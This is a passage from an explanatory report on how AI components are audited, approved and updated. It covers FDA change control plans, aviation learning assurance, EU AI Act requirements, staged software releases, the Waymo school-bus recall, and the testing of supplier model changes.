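The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's results without AI changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

The trial was not randomised, and all the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the drop in Poland.

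The two results may also both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to a supervisor who has to step in when a system fails, because the system is normally on. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. That study lasted three years, so it too could have missed a loss of skill that growing experience made up for.

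On this evidence, the danger of automation bias is much better established than that of skill loss. Hospitals could guard against both by having doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's suggestion, and by scheduling some sessions without AI. They could also use those sessions to measure whether skills were declining.

### When does embedding make auditing easier?

An auditor can usually repeat a decision by a frozen network that works alone, but has little evidence of why the network made it. The cause is easier to find in a larger system if its parts exchange outputs that people can read, the later parts depend only on those outputs, and the system stores them with the inputs and component versions. Engineers can then correct the first wrong output and rerun the later parts. A fallback controller or safety filter adds a useful record, because each intervention marks a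 moment when the network proposed something unsafe.

A system is harder to audit than the network alone when its parts exchange embeddings, when hidden state such as a login token affects later steps, or when weights change without a stored copy. Long exchanges of readable text are also hard to audit, as the low accuracy on long agent logs shows. Auditors also need records of what people did. Even if a hospital can reproduce a risk score exactly, it cannot reconstruct a treatment decision without a record of how doctors responded to the score.

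## Approving a component that keeps changing

A regulator has to judge a system before it makes any decisions, using tests of one version, whereas an auditor can look back at the version that made a decision. Suppose a maker tests a network on 10,000 X-rays, gets approval to sell it, and retrains it a year later. The new version will make different mistakes. If every version needs a new application, fixes reach patients late, but if no version needs one, the approval soon covers a product that no regulator has assessed.

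The maker of a standalone photo sorter could get most of the evidence it needs about a new network by comparing the old and new labels on the same photographs. But approval of a medical device or an aircraft covers the whole system, so a new network can also undermine the evidence about other parts, such as the measured coverage of a safety monitor.

Regulators have found three main answers.

| Rules | What the approval covers | What may change without new approval | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
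|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | One version, plus a plan for changing it | Changes that follow the plan and pass its tests | The regulator reviews the plan, and the maker tests each change | In use |
| Civil aviation, US and EU | One trained version for a stated use | Nothing in the network, though a small revision may need less evidence | The developer supplies evidence, and the aviation authority judges it | Guidance and drafts |
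| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system, plus changes planned at the first assessment | Planned changes, and others that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Often the maker itself, sometimes an outside body | Law adopted, requirements not yet in application |

### A plan for changing a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a device maker get approval for future changes along with the device. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which the agency reviews as part of the application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their impact. Congress wrote such plans into law in 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and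 issued the current version in August 2025. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found that the December version differed little from the earlier draft, apart from a title broadened from machine learning to AI in general.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps a nurse or doctor aim an ultrasound probe at the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, in its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, singled it out for using a change control plan. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients. For 237 of the patients, experts judged the images good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

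Makers do not normally publish their full plans, but with invented details, a plan for a device like this could work as follows.

1. **Description.** The maker will retrain the network on more scans of patients with obesity, whose hearts are harder to image. It will not add new views of the heart or new kinds of user.
2. **Methods.** Nurses will scan 240 new patients with the retrained version. The maker will release it only if at least 228 scans (95 percent) are usable and no group of patients falls below 90 percent.
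3. **Impact.** Better results for one group may come with worse results for another, which is why the test counts groups separately. The update also changes the images that other software receives, for example a program that estimates how well the heart pumps. The maker therefore has to test that program on the new images too.

If 231 scans are usable and every group passes, the maker can release the update without another application. If only 225 are usable, the old version stays in service. Having patients scan themselves at home would be a new use outside the plan, so the FDA would have to review it.

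The details of the test matter more when there are many updates. A rule that each version may be at most 1 percentage point worse than the one before would allow a loss of 10 points over ten releases. Comparing every version with the one the FDA authorised prevents this. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass. If each such version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and the maker tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. A plan for frequent retraining therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the test harder to pass.

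The guidance does not rule out automatic updates, or versions that differ between hospitals or patients, if the plan describes and justifies them. The updates must still follow the plan's testing methods, which in practice favours fast periodic retraining over a network whose weights change freely during use.

The FDA has authorised devices that adapt in operation. In May 2023 it cleared the dosing software of the iLet, an insulin pump system that starts from the user's body weight and then adjusts its doses to that person. The software adapts a limited set of dosing quantities, so it resembles the F-15's controller more than a deep network. In the main trial, 219 people used the system for 13 weeks, which gave 219 separate histories of adaptation. This is the right kind of evidence for a system that learns in use, but there is too little of it to rule out rare failures. If a particular failure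 never occurred in the trial, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it affects fewer than about 1.4 percent of users over 13 weeks.

### Why aviation starts with frozen networks

Aviation regulators need evidence about much rarer failures, and they treat online learning as a separate problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which continues to change through online learning. Designers may periodically retrain learned AI on data from flights, provided each new version goes through safety assurance before release. Nobody can qualify each version of a learning system, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process itself.

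Engineers cannot supply the usual evidence for aircraft software that contains a neural network, even a frozen one, because they cannot trace its thousands of trained weights back to the aircraft's requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to fill this gap with *learning assurance*. Its 2024 concept paper describes this as evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained network performs well enough on new data.

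Freezing the network keeps that evidence valid and lets engineers pool experience from the whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft carry the same network and each flies 1,000 hours without a particular failure, the fleet has a million hours of evidence about one version. By the usual statistical rule, engineers can then be 95 percent confident that the failure happens fewer than 3 times per million hours. If each aircraft's network has learned separately, engineers have only 1,000 hours of evidence about each network, and the same rule gives an upper limit of 3 failures per thousand hours. Pooling the hours would require an argument that the networks still behave alike, which is hard to make when the purpose of learning is to let them differ.

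The FAA calls learning systems, which keep changing in operation, a topic of ongoing research and says they may need new rules, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. For learned systems, which are fixed after training, it expects that existing regulations will be adequate but that methods for showing compliance will need work. It plans to gain experience in lower-risk uses first, and has worked with companies through papers tailored to individual projects.

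What a network is allowed to do depends on the system around it. Aviation engineers rate a function by the worst effect of its failure, from catastrophic to none, and assign assurance levels from A to E accordingly. EASA said in 2024 that it would at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only for aircraft uses below level B, and networks trained without labels only for uses at level D. The same runway detector might therefore qualify as an aid for a pilot who can see the runway, but not as the only guide for landing in fog.

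The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard to match. According to their slides on the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks trained offline on labelled examples, and excludes online learning to limit risk. For aircraft, it stops at level C, as EASA initially does. For air traffic systems, it goes one level higher than EASA would initially accept, so a developer could follow the standard and still not qualify.

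The standard is late. After the first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. That analysis will not necessarily lead to approval of online learning, because developers can train a network by reinforcement in a simulator and freeze it before installing it.

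EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 2025). It applies to systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not answered them by September. It also reports that a second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the responsible person may be remote or absent. Consultation on that draft ended in August.

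### What the EU AI Act asks of systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes recruitment software. A network that ranks job applicants can illustrate what four of the Act's articles would require.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and substantial changes. It does not expressly require the maker to keep every checkpoint, so a recruiter could keep a lawful log and still be unable to reproduce a decision to reject an applicant.

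Article 14 requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the mammogram experiment suggests that awareness would not be enough without changes to how the work is organised.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, makers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A recruitment network faces this problem if it learns from the performance of the people an employer hired, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. The Act requires a remedy but does not specify which one. One possibility is to interview a random sample of applicants, regardless of how the network ranked them.

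Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This is similar to the FDA's plan, but the check can be much weaker. Makers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance, so no outside reviewer has to approve the planned changes before the system goes on sale, although authorities can demand the documents later.

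None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products under EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. (A "stand-alone" system is one that is not part of a regulated product, though it can still contain many components.) Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining alone would count, and makers of older systems have a reason to argue that it does not.

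Aircraft come under the Act indirectly, through aviation law. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Releasing a new version in stages

Tests before release always miss something, so careful makers also control how a new version enters service. In *shadow operation*, the new version receives live inputs and calculates its outputs, but the old version keeps control. Engineers study cases where the two disagree. This is nearly as good as real use for a photo sorter, but for a car it has the same weakness as a test on recorded drives: it doesn't show what would happen if the new version were steering.

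In a *staged release*, a small part of the fleet gets the new version first. For example, a fleet might have 3,000 cars that each drive 300 km a day, with one dangerous event per 100,000 km under the old version and two under the new one.

| Cars with the new version | Distance in ten days | Events expected at the old rate | Events expected at the doubled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90,000 km | 0.9 | 1.8 |
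| 300 | 900,000 km | 9 | 18 |
| 3,000 | 9 million km | 90 | 180 |

The first stage can expose a gross fault, such as a car that brakes at every shadow, but the doubling can't be detected until the second stage. A *stopping rule* might end the release if the 300 cars have 15 or more events. If events occur independently, this rule would stop the bad version 79 percent of the time and a version no worse than the old one 4 percent of the time. Engineers should choose the threshold before the release, because afterwards they can usually find a reason not to count the fifteenth event.

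These calculations assume that the small group meets the same conditions as the rest. A release that reaches 300 cars in July provides no evidence about how it will handle school buses in September.

If the rule stops the release, the maker performs a *rollback*, returning to the earlier version. Engineers have to restore the old weights and also any threshold or distance correction they changed to suit the new detector. Otherwise, the rollback will create the mismatch it was meant to remove. An agent's saved notes may also have changed in the meantime. A rollback cannot undo actions already taken, such as sending an email or giving a patient a drug.

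Under online learning, engineers can roll back only if the system has saved earlier weights, and there is no obvious moment to start counting events. A system could pause learning at intervals to create a version that engineers can test and restore, but this would be close to periodic retraining.

### A recall that reached every robotaxi

US car makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves the driving software before release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and require a recall. In October 2025 it began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of the company's driverless taxis going around a stopped school bus. In December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles.

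Waymo had installed corrected software across the affected fleet by 17 November, before it filed the recall, and no car had to go to a garage. This is a great advantage over a mechanical recall, in which some owners never bring their cars in, but a bad update could put the same new fault in every car. A slow staged release limits that risk but leaves most cars unrepaired in the meantime, so the maker has to weigh the danger of the existing fault against the possible danger of a new one. The maker could partly avoid this choice by keeping the cars out of the situation that exposes the fault until the fix has passed its tests, for example by not driving near schools at bus times.

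The school district in Austin, Texas, provided an outside check. Its buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass illegally. The district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, at least five of them after the company said it had updated the software. These counts showed that violations continued after the update, and they did not depend on Waymo's sensors or its definition of a violation. They could not show whether the update reduced the rate of violations, because they did not include the times when a Waymo car met a bus and stopped correctly.

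Violations continued after the recall. The NTSB described one from January 2026 in a preliminary report. The car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Rerunning earlier failures on the new software might not have found this problem, because the wrong answer came from a person. A completed recall shows that every car has the new software, but someone has to keep counting the whole system's violations, including those caused by the people who assist it, to find out whether the new software works.

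### When the supplier changes the model

Waymo controls its own software, but a company that builds an agent on another firm's language model may not know that the model has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that this undermines a basic assumption of certification, that the owner can freeze the system that passed the assessment.

An insurer might use an agent to sort claims and send the simple ones for payment. Even if the insurer has tested the agent thoroughly and changes nothing, the agent could begin to treat some disputed claims as simple after the supplier updates the model. Changes to the supplier's instructions to the model, the classifiers around it, or the routing of requests could have a similar effect. Anthropic changed its routing, for example, when it replaced the older model that handled some of Fable's flagged requests.

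A person chatting with the model might notice that a new version's answers have a different style. In the insurer's system, the next program receives only the word "simple" or "disputed", which both versions write the same way.

Change control plans are not enough by themselves to solve this problem, because a maker can commit to testing every update before release only if it controls when updates arrive. Suppliers often offer fixed, dated versions, which give the maker that control temporarily, but they eventually withdraw each version, and the maker has to move to another by a date it did not choose. A contract can require notice of changes and a period in which the old and new versions are both available. Article 25 of the AI Act will require a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the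 maker needs to comply.

The owner can also test for unannounced changes by running the same set of cases every day. Suppose the insurer uses 500 old claims with known answers. If an update changes the answer on 2 percent of claims, the test will almost certainly reveal it. If it changes the answer on 1 claim in 1,000, the test will miss it 61 percent of the time, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.61. Language models can give different answers to the same question without any update, so the insurer first has to measure how much they normally vary. A rule outside the model, such as a human check on every payment above a set amount, applies whichever version is running.

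Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case with each round of testing, a separate body to examine it, and a registry that preserves the approved versions. This would help the insurer show what it had assessed and when, but it would not preserve the model itself if the supplier keeps the only copy. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the insurer can run the same file for as long as it likes, but it then becomes responsible for finding the model's faults and deciding when to replace it.
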